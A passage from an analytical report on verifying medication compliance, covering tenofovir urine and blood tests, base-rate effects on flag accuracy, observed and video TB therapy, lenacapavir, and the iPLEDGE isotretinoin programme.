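What a biological test can show about compliance depends heavily on what its accuracy is measured against. Rapid urine tests, which work like a home pregnancy test and give an immediate result, are the best example. The University of California San Francisco and Abbott developed one with a threshold of 1,500 ng/mL. PrEPVacc used a different one from UrSure, a company that sells adherence tests. Else and colleagues give a threshold of 650 ng/mL for UrSure's rapid test.

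| Test | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott rapid test | Laboratory measurement of tenofovir in urine | 97–99% | 97–99% |
| UrSure rapid test | The recent-dose marker in blood spots (PrEPVacc) | 86% | 95% |
| Laboratory measurement with the Abbott test's threshold | Doses that people were known to have taken or missed | 36% | 93% |

The top row, which Else and colleagues cite from earlier work, shows that the Abbott test measures the drug in urine very well. The PrEPVacc figures show that the UrSure test usually agrees with another biological marker covering similar days. Kansiime and colleagues treat people with the drug as the group to detect, so the table swaps their two figures.

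Only the bottom row concerns whether people took their tablets, and its data come from 14 healthy volunteers who stopped taking tenofovir. Else and colleagues measured the volunteers' urine in a laboratory and applied the 1,500 ng/mL threshold. Four days after the last dose, when the volunteers had effectively missed three tablets, only five of them (36%) had fallen below the threshold. One person was already below it one day after the last dose, when nobody had yet missed a tablet. Fourteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between 97% and 36% is too wide to be due to chance. *A Real-Time Urine Tenofovir Assay Improves Drug Adherence Among People With HIV* gives the Abbott test a window of 24 to 48 hours, yet most of these volunteers would still have passed after four days.

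Else and colleagues defend the low sensitivity, arguing that a clinic should avoid distressing patients by wrongly telling them they aren't taking their drug. A higher threshold would catch more missed doses, but would also flag more people who had missed none. *Diagnostic accuracy of point-of-care urine tenofovir test* (Naidu, Tlhaku and colleagues, August 2026) compares a rapid test that has a 1,500 ng/mL threshold with laboratory results in a South African treatment programme. It separately examines how the rapid test's results relate to patients' viral loads and whether they stay in care.

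Blood-spot thresholds involve a similar choice. According to *Adherence thresholds for emtricitabine-tenofovir disoproxil fumarate preexposure prophylaxis against HIV acquisition*, an American study of observed dosing set the standard cut-offs for two, four and seven tablets a week at 350, 700 and 1,250 femtomoles per punch. Each cut-off is the rounded 25th percentile of levels in people who took that many tablets, so about a quarter of people who take a tablet every day fall below the daily threshold. That is acceptable for describing a group, but as a test of one person's daily compliance, the threshold would have a specificity of only about 75%. Studies also set different thresholds. *Adherence thresholds of tenofovir diphosphate in dried blood spots* lists one study that defined optimal use as seven doses a week, with a cut-off of 1,246 femtomoles per punch, and another that defined it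 as six doses, with a cut-off of 1,050.

Two studies compared several measures by the share of pairs each measure ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%. *Utility of Different Adherence Measures for PrEP* followed 45 people in Uganda and Kenya and used electronic monitoring as the standard. Self-report scored 53% and hair 85%, and hair combined with either plasma or self-report scored above 90%. Self-report therefore added something to hair despite being barely better than guessing alone, though with only 45 people a combined model can easily look more accurate than it is.

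In *Comparison of Subjective and Objective Adherence Measures for Preexposure Prophylaxis*, Musinguzi, Collins and colleagues (2016) instead used plasma tests as the standard, in a much larger group from Partners PrEP. Three kinds of self-report scored between 52% and 56%, unannounced pill counts 58%, and electronic monitoring 70%. Monitoring and plasma results may differ partly because the electronic bottle cap covers a month, while plasma covers a few days. Both studies suggest that biological tests and electronic monitoring provide information that self-report does not.

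### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a clinic's test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags a patient. The probability that she is non-compliant depends on both figures and on the *base rate*, the share of subjects who are non-compliant, so it is not necessarily 90% or 95%.

Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 30% (300) are non-compliant. The test flags 270 of them, and also 5% of the 700 compliant patients, or 35. Of the 305 flags, 270 are right, or about 89%. Now suppose that only 2% (20) are non-compliant. The test flags 18 of these and 49 of the 980 compliant patients, so only 18 of 67 flags are right, or about 27%. In general, if p is the base rate:

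Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but the second group has many more compliant people to flag by mistake. The urine test in PrEPVacc closely matches the first case. About 31% of the participants had no trace of the recent-dose marker, and 89% of the urine flags agreed with that marker. If only 2% of participants had lacked the marker, about 26% of the flags would have been right.

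Base rates vary widely even among trials of a single drug. *Model-based predictions of protective HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis adherence levels in cisgender women* reports that tenofovir was undetectable in 19% of samples in Partners PrEP and 71% in VOICE. At those base rates, flags from our imaginary test would be right 81% and 98% of the time. But a pass would be less reassuring in VOICE, where about one in five people who passed would be non-compliant.

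### Confirming a flag before acting on it

A second test can remove most of the mistaken flags. In the 2% example, retesting the 67 flagged patients with an equally accurate test would leave about 16 correct flags and two or three mistaken ones, raising the share that are correct from 27% to about 87%. However, the clinic would then miss nearly four of the 20 non-compliant patients instead of two.

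This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Reanalysing the same urine in a laboratory can correct a misread strip, but if the patient clears tenofovir unusually fast, both tests will flag her. A better confirmation uses a test that fails for different reasons. A blood spot would help because one missed dose barely affects it, though it measures something slightly different. A fresh sample a month later is weaker still, because she may have changed her behaviour by then.

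HIV testing in VOICE offers a good model for what to do in the meantime. If any rapid test was positive, staff stopped the woman's study product at once, then confirmed the result with two further kinds of laboratory test before counting her as infected. Pausing the product was cautious and reversible, but a diagnosis should not be based on a single rapid test.

By the same reasoning, a small, reversible response to a flag needs much weaker evidence than a large, permanent penalty. If a clinic removed everyone flagged in the 2% example from its programme, nearly three-quarters of the people it removed would have done nothing wrong. If it offered them a conversation instead, those wrongly flagged would lose a few minutes and perhaps feel some embarrassment.

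*Discrepancies Between Self-Reported Adherence and a Biomarker of Adherence in Real-World Settings* (Hebel, Kahn-Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes two American clinics that gave extra support, without a test, to patients who admitted trouble taking PrEP. The clinics tested urine only from patients who said they were managing, and 564 of 3,987 tests (14.1%) indicated no dose for at least 48 hours. The clinics gave those patients the same extra support. This seems a sensible use of testing, because patients who say they are managing are more likely to be wrong than patients who admit trouble.

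This result calls for some caution because three of the nine researchers worked for UrSure, which sells such tests. Some of the 1,520 patients tested may also have been flagged more than once. If the laboratory test had the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity of our example, nearly a third of the flags would have been mistaken. That would be a serious problem if flagged patients lost their prescriptions, but it matters much less when a flag leads only to help.

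### Tests for forbidden substances

Some risk controls require a person to avoid a substance. A smoker may have to quit before surgery, or a patient with liver disease may have to stop drinking before a transplant. In these cases, a test that detects the substance suggests that the person has not complied.

The usual marker for smoking is cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Its half-life is about 16 hours, close to tenofovir's. If a smoker has 200 ng/mL of cotinine in her blood and the threshold is 3, the formula gives a window of about four days. For alcohol, doctors increasingly use phosphatidylethanol (PEth), which forms in the membranes of red blood cells when alcohol is present. Its half-life ranges from roughly four to ten days depending on the person, so it can reveal drinking over several weeks.

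A long detection window prevents one recent dose from passing for regular use when a substance is required. When a substance is forbidden, a long window catches more violations, but it can also catch use from before the ban. Suppose a heavy drinker has a PEth level of 200 ng/mL and stops completely. At a half-life of seven days, her level will take about 23 days to fall to 20. A clinic that tests her after two weeks will still find PEth, even though she has stopped drinking. Measuring her level at the start and checking that it keeps falling would work better.

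Cheating also works differently depending on whether a drug is forbidden or required. Drinking a lot of water dilutes urine, which may help someone hide a forbidden drug but makes someone who takes a required drug look less compliant. Substituting another person's urine is easier when the drug is forbidden, because almost anyone who abstains can supply a clean sample, while a patient faking a tenofovir result would need urine from someone who takes tenofovir.

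A person can test positive without having violated the requirement. Nicotine from patches and e-cigarettes produces cotinine, so a patient who has quit smoking with patches will test positive for it. A breath test for carbon monoxide can distinguish smoking from patch use, but it detects only smoking within about the past day.

In its 2020 update, the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco recommends biochemical checks in trials of quitting smoking when feasible. In its 2002 guidance, it considered them less necessary in large studies with little personal contact, where participants feel less pressure to claim success. For alcohol, an international group of experts agreed in Basel in 2022 to treat a PEth level below 20 ng/mL as compatible with abstinence or low consumption, so a result in that range can't prove that someone drank nothing. They agreed to treat a level of 200 ng/mL or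 more as a strong sign of heavy, long-term drinking.

### What no test shows

A laboratory result describes whoever provided the sample. When a nurse draws blood from a patient she has identified, the clinic can be fairly sure whose blood it is. If the patient fills a cup in private or posts a sample from home, the clinic is again relying on the patient's word, this time about whose sample it is. Staff can watch the patient give the sample or check its temperature, but watching is intrusive and may discourage people from attending.

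A test also cannot show why a dose is missing, so the clinic has to ask, and the answer will be another self-report. A low drug level could mean that a woman forgot her tablets, felt sick, lost them or decided to stop. She may also have been following instructions. VOICE staff withheld the study product for a total of 246 person-years, mostly because women had become pregnant, and a woman without tablets for that reason would also have tested negative.

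Finally, a test cannot show what happened outside the period it covers, and even within that period it may not show whether someone took a dose when it mattered. PrEPVacc advised participants to take a tablet daily but also told them that the drug works when taken around the time of sex. In interviews, 88% said they had taken a tablet before at least three of the five sex acts that researchers asked about. Someone who has sex rarely and takes tablets only around those times could have a low average drug level and still be well protected. This probably doesn't explain most of the low levels, since 59% of participants were sex workers, but a blood spot alone cannot show which participants it applies to.

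## What does watching the dose add?

A biological test infers a dose from what it leaves in the body. An observer who sees a patient swallow a tablet can confirm the dose without relying on a half-life or a threshold. Most of the evidence on observed dosing comes from tuberculosis. Treatment lasts at least six months, and patients often feel well long before it ends, but stopping early can lead to relapse, further infections and drug resistance.

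Doctors in Madras and Hong Kong used observed dosing in studies as early as the 1960s. The World Health Organization later made it part of a strategy that also includes free drugs and better laboratories. If a country adopts the strategy and then cures more patients, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from watching. Trials that compare observed with unobserved treatment are therefore better evidence than national cure rates.

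### What the observer's record proves

*Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis* (Karumbi and Garner, 2015) reviewed 11 randomised trials with 5,662 participants. Observers, including nurses, community health workers, relatives and former tuberculosis patients, watched patients take their tablets at a clinic, at home or in a volunteer's home and recorded each dose.

An observer's record of a dose is strong evidence that the patient took it that day, if the observer is honest and checks that she swallowed it. A nurse has little reason to lie for a patient, though one with a target to meet might record a dose for someone who never came. A husband who keeps his wife's record may not want to report that she missed a dose. His record still comes from someone other than the patient, but he is less independent of her than a nurse is.

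A gap in the record means only that nobody saw the patient take a dose. English clinics often observe doses on weekdays and leave patients to take the weekend's tablets alone, so even a perfect record covers only five of every seven doses, or 71%. If a clinic counts every gap as a missed dose, it will wrongly flag patients who took their tablets at home. Counting every gap as a dose taken means relying on the patient's word again.

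### Does watching improve cure?

Watching can give a clinic better evidence about doses without curing more patients. If a patient stops coming, the nurse will know exactly when the visits stopped, but the patient won't resume treatment unless someone finds her and persuades her to return. Watching also can't improve the cure rate much if most patients would have taken their tablets anyway.

Five of the trials that Karumbi and Garner reviewed, with 1,645 participants, compared cure rates in patients who were observed taking their tablets and patients who took them on their own. A patient counted as cured if tests had found tuberculosis bacteria in their sputum at the start of treatment but not in the last month. The cure rate was 8% higher in relative terms with observation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9% lower to 27% higher. Results for completing treatment were similar. The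 trials therefore don't show a clear benefit, although they don't rule out a useful one.

The results also varied with how often the unobserved patients had contact with health services:

| Contact for unobserved patients | Trials | Participants | Relative change in cure rate with observation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2 | 900 | 15% higher (6% to 25% higher) |
| Every two weeks | 1 | 497 | 4% lower (17% lower to 12% higher) |
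| Weekly | 2 | 248 | 10% lower (32% lower to 21% higher) |

Most of the favourable evidence comes from a Thai trial with 836 participants, in which 76% of observed patients were cured, compared with 67% of the others. The unobserved patients collected their tablets once a month. The observed patients chose someone, usually a relative, to watch them take their tablets every day, and a health worker visited their homes every two weeks. These visits might have helped even if nobody had watched the doses. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the table compares only a few trials in different countries.

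Other reviews reach similar conclusions. Pasipanodya and Gumbo (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure*, found observed treatment no better than self-administered treatment at preventing treatment failure, relapse or drug resistance. *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?* surveys four reviews and finds very little high-quality evidence that observation cures more patients. Because the reviews draw on a small and probably overlapping set of trials, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

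The survey also notes that eight observational studies in one of the reviews favoured watching patients take their doses. Such studies can mislead because patients who agree to come to a clinic every day may already be more committed to treatment or have easier lives than those who don't. *Impact of Community-Based DOT on Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes* reports a 24% higher cure rate when people in the community watched patients take their doses, but it pooled one randomised trial with two observational studies. It found no clear effect on treatment completion, deaths or treatment failure.

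Cure rates seem to depend little on who watches the patient take the dose. Karumbi and Garner found similar results whether patients were observed at home or at a clinic, and whether the observer was a relative or a community health worker. This doesn't show that relatives keep records as accurately as community health workers, because treatment can succeed or fail whether or not the record is accurate.

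In Pakistan, treatment observed at a health facility also cost more, at about $310 per patient compared with $164 for treatment that patients managed themselves. Karumbi and Garner suggest that policymakers reconsider strategies that depend on observation, and look at money and travel problems, motivation, and following up patients who stop coming. That seems reasonable if the aim is cure, but a researcher who needs to know how many doses each patient took still has good reason to pay for observation.

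### Watching by video

With video observation, the patient and health worker don't have to meet in person. The patient either films herself taking each dose on a phone, for the health worker to watch later, or takes it during a live video call. In *Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (2019), Story, Aldridge and colleagues randomly assigned 226 patients in England to daily recorded videos or to in-person observation three to five times a week. More than half had a history of homelessness, imprisonment, drug use, alcohol problems or mental health problems.

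Over the first two months, 70% of the video group completed at least 80% of their scheduled observations, compared with 31% of the in-person group. The video group also had more observations scheduled, so the difference in recorded doses was even larger, at about 45 per patient by video and 16 in person.

Much of the gap arose because many patients never got started with in-person observation. Only 49% of the in-person group completed a week of observation, compared with 90% of the video group. Among patients who completed a week, 77% of the video group and 63% of the in-person group reached the 80% target. This second comparison is weaker because the groups are no longer random.

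The main analysis also counted videos that arrived but would not play. That is fair to patients, who couldn't control whether a file was corrupted, but an unplayable video doesn't prove that anyone took a tablet. When Story and colleagues counted only videos that showed the patient taking all the medicines, the video group's success rate fell from 70% to 61%. Video still did much better than in-person observation overall, but among patients who had completed a first week the gap shrank to 67% for video against 63% for in-person observation, a difference that could easily be chance.

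Despite the large difference in observed doses, the trial found no significant difference in sputum cultures at two months, completion of treatment or hospital admissions. Patients in the in-person group may have taken many of their tablets unobserved. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest difference in health.

In New York, in-person observation already worked well, and video improved on it only slightly. *In-Person vs Electronic Directly Observed Therapy for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* (Burzynski, Mangan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods by assigning patients to use both, in random order, for 20 scheduled weekday doses each. Patients could choose where to meet the health worker. Among the 173 patients in the main analysis, staff observed 87.2% of doses in person and 89.8% by live or recorded video. The trial was designed to test whether video was no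 more than 10 percentage points worse, and the result was clearly within that margin. It couldn't show which method cures more people, since every patient was meant to use both.

The English and New York results are compatible because the advantage of video depends on how difficult patients find in-person observation. In *Recommendations for Use of Video Directly Observed Therapy During Tuberculosis Treatment*, Mangan, Woodruff and colleagues (2023) similarly summarise the wider research as showing that clinics observe more doses by video, while similar shares of patients complete treatment and clear the infection with either method. On this basis, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now accepts video as equivalent to in-person observation.

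### Bottle caps and ingestible sensors

Electronic devices can record doses without an observer. The electronic bottle caps described earlier log each opening of the bottle, but not whether anyone swallowed a tablet.

An ingestible sensor is a device that the patient swallows with the drug. Stomach fluid activates it, and it signals a patch on the patient's skin, which sends the time of the dose to a phone. *Digital adherence technology to improve medication adherence in tuberculosis patients*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, describes an American trial by Browne and colleagues with 61 participants. The sensors confirmed 93% of prescribed doses, compared with 63% for in-person observation.

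This result is impressive, but weekends may explain much of the gap. If health workers observe doses only on weekdays, they can't confirm more than 71% of a daily prescription, however reliable the patients are. The 63% is also a rough estimate, because the comparison group had only 20 people.

| Method | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In-person observation | The patient took a dose in front of the observer | Doses on days without a visit |
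| Recorded video | The person on screen took a dose | Doses with no video or a corrupted one |
| Electronic cap | Someone opened the bottle at a particular time | Whether anyone swallowed a tablet |
| Ingestible sensor | A sensor reached the stomach of the person wearing the patch | Doses taken without the patch |
| Injection at a clinic | Staff gave the drug on a particular date | Whether the patient will return for the next one |

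None of these records shows that the body absorbed the drug or that the drug worked. A patient who vomits an hour after a dose may have a perfect record from any of the first four methods.

### When one injection replaces 182 tablets

A long-acting injection leaves fewer acts to verify. Lenacapavir, an HIV drug injected under the skin, prevents infection for about six months. A woman on daily PrEP tablets would have to take 182 in 26 weeks, nearly all unobserved. With lenacapavir she has to attend one appointment, and the clinic that gives the injection also records it.

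The PURPOSE 1 trial compared the injection with two kinds of daily tablet in girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. Both tablets contained emtricitabine, one with the newer form of tenofovir and the other with the older form. Every participant received both injections and tablets, with placebos for the treatments she was not assigned, so all the groups had the same appointments and the same number of tablets to take. The researchers tested dried blood spots from a random 10% of each tablet group to estimate how many tablets participants took.

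| Group | Participants | HIV infections | Infections per 100 person-years | Under two tablets a week at week 8 | Under two tablets a week at week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir injection | 2,134 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Tablet with newer tenofovir | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 | 34% | 84% |
| Tablet with older tenofovir | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 | 50% | 93% |

The researchers estimated a background rate of 2.41 infections per 100 person-years among everyone screened for the trial. The rate among women given the newer tablet was not significantly lower. But within this group, women whose blood tests indicated at least two tablets a week had about one-ninth the odds of infection of women whose tests indicated fewer. Women who take more tablets may differ in other ways, but low use probably explains most of the tablets' poor results.

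Staff gave about 92% of injections on time at both week 26 and week 52, where "on time" means within 28 weeks of the previous injection. The clinic knows the same day if a patient misses an appointment and can call her, but if she stops taking tablets the day after a visit, it may not find out for months, or ever if it relies on her word.

The injection still leaves some acts unobserved. Participants also took two lenacapavir tablets on the day of the first injection and two more the next day, which an ordinary patient would probably take at home. About 11% of the lenacapavir group had stopped the trial treatment by the time of the analysis, for reasons including pregnancy, withdrawal and losing touch with the trial.

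PURPOSE 1 also can't show whether people are more likely to keep using injections than tablets, because everyone in it received both. In the PURPOSE 5 study, people in the UK and France stayed on lenacapavir longer than on daily tablets, according to an abstract in *Abstract Supplement HIV Glasgow 8–11 November 2026, Glasgow, UK/Virtual*. Attendance may be lower in ordinary clinics, which have fewer staff to remind people.

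The harm can occur even when the record of injections is perfect. *Recent Developments in HIV Antivirals* describes PURPOSE 2, a similar trial mostly among gay and bisexual men, in which two of 2,183 people who received lenacapavir became infected. Both had the expected level of the drug in their blood, which confirmed that they had complied, but their virus carried a mutation that makes it resistant to the drug.

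### Testosterone-lowering treatment after sexual offences

With lenacapavir, researchers could count infections and compare them with the background rate. Drug treatment to prevent sexual reoffending is harder to judge because there is much less evidence about how the drug affects reoffending.

*One a Day Keeps the Prison Away* (Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues, 2024) describes a service for people convicted of sexual offences. The service began in 2007 as a pilot at Whatton, an English prison, and later expanded nationally. Its psychiatrists typically prescribe antidepressants to men preoccupied with sexual thoughts, and testosterone-lowering drugs to men with compulsive or excessive sexual behaviour. The testosterone-lowering drug they prescribe most often is cyproterone acetate, a daily tablet. Another group, the GnRH agonists, stops the body from producing most of its testosterone. Doctors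 usually give these drugs as an injection that lasts one or more months.

With an injection, the clinic's record shows that the man received the drug. A blood test can then show whether his testosterone has fallen, which could reveal that he is secretly taking testosterone to counteract the drug. With tablets, the clinic needs to watch him take each dose or rely more on the blood test.

Neither the injection record nor the blood test shows that he is less likely to reoffend. Lower testosterone usually reduces sexual drive, but men also offend for reasons such as anger, loneliness or beliefs about their victims, which the drug may not change. The part of the risk that is hardest to measure still depends on self-report, because the psychiatrist has to ask him whether his sexual thoughts have become less intrusive. A man hoping for parole has an obvious reason to say that they have.

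Lievesley and colleagues cite studies that found reductions in libido, arousal and sexual fantasies, but call this research dated and sparse. They also note the lack of randomised trials among people who have committed sexual crimes. Without random assignment, a lower reoffending rate among treated men could mean that the drug works or that men who volunteer for it were already more determined to change.

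A convincing trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of untreated men would be convicted of another sexual offence within five years, and treatment would halve this. Researchers would need to follow about 430 men in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they would still miss offences that nobody reported. Lievesley and colleagues interviewed all ten men taking cyproterone at their research site.

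The weak evidence of benefit is a more serious problem because of the side effects, which include breast growth, weight gain, loss of bone density and liver damage. In 2020, the MHRA published evidence that the risk of meningioma, a usually non-cancerous tumour of the membrane around the brain and spinal cord, rises with the total amount of cyproterone a person has taken. International psychiatric guidelines recommend monitoring testosterone and bone density during treatment. A reliable dosing record is useful whether or not the drug reduces reoffending, because a doctor needs to know a patient's total dose to judge the risk of meningioma.

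Critics also question whether a prisoner can freely consent. A man who must show that his risk has fallen before he can get parole may feel obliged to accept any treatment on offer. One reply is that treatment in England and Wales is voluntary, whereas a Belgian forensic hospital required patients to take the drugs as a condition of admission. Another is that some men want the treatment for their own sake. All ten men in the English study said they had wanted to change their sexual thoughts or behaviour, and one said he was so embarrassed by unwanted erections that he asked whether any medicine could help.

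These accounts deserve weight because they describe distress that a psychiatrist might otherwise overlook. But the study included only men who were still taking the drug, so it could not show how men who had refused it or stopped taking it felt about the pressure. Nine of the ten had been taking it for nine months or less, which is too short to judge long-term harms such as bone loss.

Better verification could make consent less free. If a parole board treats a complete injection record as proof of lower risk, a man who stops because of side effects may lose his chance of release, even though nobody has shown that stopping makes him more dangerous.

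## How does a drug-safety programme combine tests with declarations?

Isotretinoin is dangerous when someone taking it as prescribed becomes pregnant, so watching patients take it would do little for safety. The American programme, iPLEDGE, controls the supply instead. A pharmacist can dispense a month's capsules only after a central computer system has recorded a negative pregnancy test and declarations from the doctor and the patient. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing document for outside advisers, describes iPLEDGE as the agency's largest programme of this kind, with more than 300,000 new patients a year.

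### One prescription, step by step

iPLEDGE REMS's *Prescriber Guide* (2026) sets out the current rules, including changes that the FDA approved in February 2026. According to NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, those changes were due to take effect on 8 August.

A patient first sees a doctor enrolled in the programme. The doctor records whether she can get pregnant, and patients who never have sex or whose partners have had a vasectomy still count as able to. The doctor then explains the risks, obtains her signed consent and checks that a first pregnancy test, done in a clinic or laboratory, is negative.

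For the next 30 days she must either use two forms of contraception or have no sex that could lead to pregnancy. One form must be a "primary" method, such as the pill or an implant, and the other a barrier method, such as condoms. An implant alone is not enough, although it would be in the UK. At the end of the 30 days she has a second test in a medical setting, during the first five days of her period if her cycle is regular.

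The doctor enters the pregnancy test result on the iPLEDGE website, confirms that the patient has been counselled, and records her two methods of contraception or her commitment to abstinence. The patient logs in separately, answers questions about the risks and enters her methods herself. She may look up the answers in her patient guide. The pharmacist then requests an authorisation number, which the system issues only if every entry has been made.

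The patient has seven days to collect the capsules, counting the day of the test. If she gives a sample on 1 March, she must collect them by the end of 7 March. The pharmacist supplies at most 30 days' worth, so she needs a new test and new declarations every month. Once she has started treatment, her doctor may let her test at home.

| Step | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
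| Tests before treatment | Tested in a medical setting | Very recent conceptions |
| Counselling and consent | Witnessed by the doctor | Whether she follows the advice |
| Contraception or abstinence | Declared by the patient | Whether she does what she declared |
| Questions about the risks | Tested, but unsupervised | Who answered, and whether she acts on the knowledge |
| Monthly tests during treatment | Tested in a clinic, or declared if she tests at home | For home tests, whether the result is genuine |
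| Authorisation and dispensing | Recorded by the system and the pharmacy | Whether she shares or saves the capsules |

The only biological test in this process is for pregnancy, which the programme is meant to prevent. For contraception, the programme still relies on the patient's own report. FDA describes one cross-check, in which the system refuses authorisation if the patient and doctor enter different primary methods of contraception. But the doctor usually knows the method only because the patient named it, so a match may show only that she gave the same answer twice. FDA staff valued the check mainly because it makes both of them reconsider the choice every month.

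Even the test result reaches the system as a declaration, because the doctor types it in. When the FDA reviewed the programme in 2023, the system did not record where or how the test was done. An authorisation number therefore confirms that a doctor reported a negative result, and that report is good evidence of the result only if doctors report honestly.

A monthly test detects conceptions during treatment too late to prevent exposure, and these are the most common kind. They made up 62% to 72% of reported pregnancies in the five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021. Where the length of exposure was known, the median was 16 or 17 days. The monthly tests probably shortened exposure by prompting patients to stop treatment.

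### From education to stickers to a registry

American regulators adopted this system after two weaker ones failed. The FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982 with warnings on the label and letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer started a programme of patient education, consent forms and recommended pregnancy tests. Compliance was voluntary, according to *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History* (Epps, 2023), but surveys of patients and doctors showed how often they ignored the advice. According to an assessment that FDA advisers heard in 2000, 36% of women of childbearing age had not had a pregnancy test before treatment.

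In October 2001 the manufacturer introduced a yellow sticker for doctors to put on each prescription. It certified that the patient had had two negative pregnancy tests, had chosen two forms of contraception and had signed a consent form. Pharmacists could check for the sticker, but it was only the doctor's attestation. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried one, yet about 9% of women who said their prescription had a sticker also said they had not had a pregnancy test.

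iPLEDGE fully replaced these programmes in March 2006. Its registry requires a named doctor to enter a dated test result before the pharmacist can dispense the drug, so a missing result now blocks the prescription. A dishonest doctor can still enter a false one, but the entry stays on file, and the programme can permanently bar someone who breaks its rules. From 2017 to 2021, pharmacists dispensed only 0.6 to 2 prescriptions per 10,000 without authorisation.

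That compliance seems to depend on the power to withhold the drug. Patients must also take a pregnancy test after the last dose and another 30 days later, when they no longer need anything from the pharmacy. From March to December 2021, 80.2% of those who finished treatment did not complete these tests. Lack of awareness does not fully explain this, since 83.4% of patients answered a question about the rule correctly. The tests matter because 16 of the 184 pregnancies in that period began within 30 days of the end of treatment.

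### Has iPLEDGE reduced pregnancies?

iPLEDGE's registry received reports of 182 to 189 pregnancies in each of the five periods, and more than 93% of them involved exposure to isotretinoin. FDA puts the rate at about one per 1,000 patients who could get pregnant and had received at least one authorisation. The registry's total since it began is 2,720, which leaves 1,794 for the first 11 years, or about 163 a year.

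FDA staff called the recent numbers stable and concluded that the programme was meeting its goal of preventing fetal exposure. But the last period covered only about nine months. At the same pace, a full year would have produced about 236 pregnancies, a quarter more than the year before. Use of the drug was growing too, so the rate rose less between the last two periods, from 9.2 to 10.0 pregnancies per 100,000 prescriptions for men and women. That difference could be due to chance.

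Reported pregnancies alone can't show whether the programme worked. A woman who stops taking isotretinoin, ends the pregnancy and never tells her dermatologist may not appear in the registry. A stricter programme can also raise the reported count while the true number falls, because it requires doctors to report pregnancies they might not have reported before. And a real fall could have another cause, such as a switch to more reliable contraceptives. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparable group of patients outside the programme and a way of finding pregnancies that did not depend on reports.

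The manufacturers' evidence does not supply this. In its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), IPMG, the group of companies that sell isotretinoin, charts pregnancy rates only from 2006, when iPLEDGE was already running. It compares them with 45 unintended pregnancies a year per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. A typical course of isotretinoin lasts 15 to 20 weeks, over which the general rate would produce only 13 to 17 pregnancies per 1,000 women. The patients have also promised to avoid pregnancy, unlike many women in the general population.

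Canada offers a better comparison because its programme includes similar precautions but no system to monitor them. IPMG cites 24.9 pregnancies per 1,000 Canadian users, but that figure includes pregnancies after treatment. In the same study, the rate during treatment was the 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 mentioned earlier, still several times the American rate. Some of this gap may come from how pregnancies were counted, since the Canadian researchers searched health records while iPLEDGE relies on reports. The comparison therefore favours iPLEDGE but does not show how much of the difference is due to iPLEDGE.

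The evidence that the second test before treatment prevents harm is stronger. In iPLEDGE's first 16 reporting years, at least 516 patients had a negative test at enrolment and a positive one after the 30-day wait, before receiving any isotretinoin. The true number is probably higher, because doctors did not have to report such pregnancies until December 2021. Without the test, some might have noticed in time that they were pregnant, but many would probably have started the drug while pregnant.

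The same 516 cases show the limits of the declarations. All of these patients were supposed to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex during the 30-day wait. Some may have conceived too soon before the first test for it to detect the pregnancy. The others became pregnant during the wait because their contraception failed or they did not follow the rule.

An anonymous survey of 75 women provides more direct evidence about behaviour. Of the 39 who were sexually active, 12 (31%) had at least once used only one contraceptive method or none. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 46%. The answers are still self-reports, but these women were admitting to breaking the rule, and anonymity meant they didn't risk losing their prescriptions by doing so. If the survey is even roughly representative, a pregnancy rate near one in 1,000 can coexist with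 frequent breaches of the contraception rule.

### Should the programme accept declared abstinence?

In the 2021 reporting period, abstinence was the most common contraceptive choice among patients who could get pregnant. The iPLEDGE REMS guide accepts abstinence when it is a lifestyle choice, such as a religious practice, but advises against relying on it for someone who is abstinent only because they have no partner at the moment.

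The case for accepting abstinence is that a patient who isn't having sex gains no protection from contraception, while the combined pill would expose her to a risk of blood clots. Many patients are also young; in 2021, about 46% of those who could get pregnant were between 12 and 19. Requiring contraception without exception would deny treatment to anyone who refused it for religious reasons, even if she had no chance of becoming pregnant.

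The objection to relying on a patient's plan to abstain is that nobody can check it and plans change. The guide itself lists sex by patients who had planned to abstain as one of the most common reasons for pregnancy. In the five periods that FDA reviewed, doctors gave this as a reason for 18% to 26% of pregnancies.

Those percentages depend partly on how many patients chose abstinence. In 2021 more patients relied on abstinence than on the pill with condoms, but among those who became pregnant, more had declared the pill with condoms. Patients who declared abstinence therefore became pregnant at a lower rate. Their age may explain part of the difference, and the lower rate doesn't prove that they all abstained. But it suggests that removing abstinence as an option would not necessarily reduce pregnancies, particularly if the patients affected chose the pill and condoms instead.

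The rule for changing methods is a more serious weakness. A patient who declared abstinence and then wants to start having sex must go 30 days without isotretinoin while she uses two forms of contraception, with a pregnancy test at the start and end of that period. IPMG defends the wait because some contraceptives take time to work and an early test can miss a pregnancy. But a patient who reports the change loses a month of treatment, which she could have avoided by not reporting it.

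Some patients do report the change. The system refused authorisation 6,538 times for this reason in the 2021 period, though one patient can account for several refusals. Nobody knows how many others made a change without reporting it. A shorter wait for patients who choose a copper intrauterine device, which the guide lists as effective immediately, might encourage more of them to report the change, although early pregnancies could still go undetected.

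### Burden and delay

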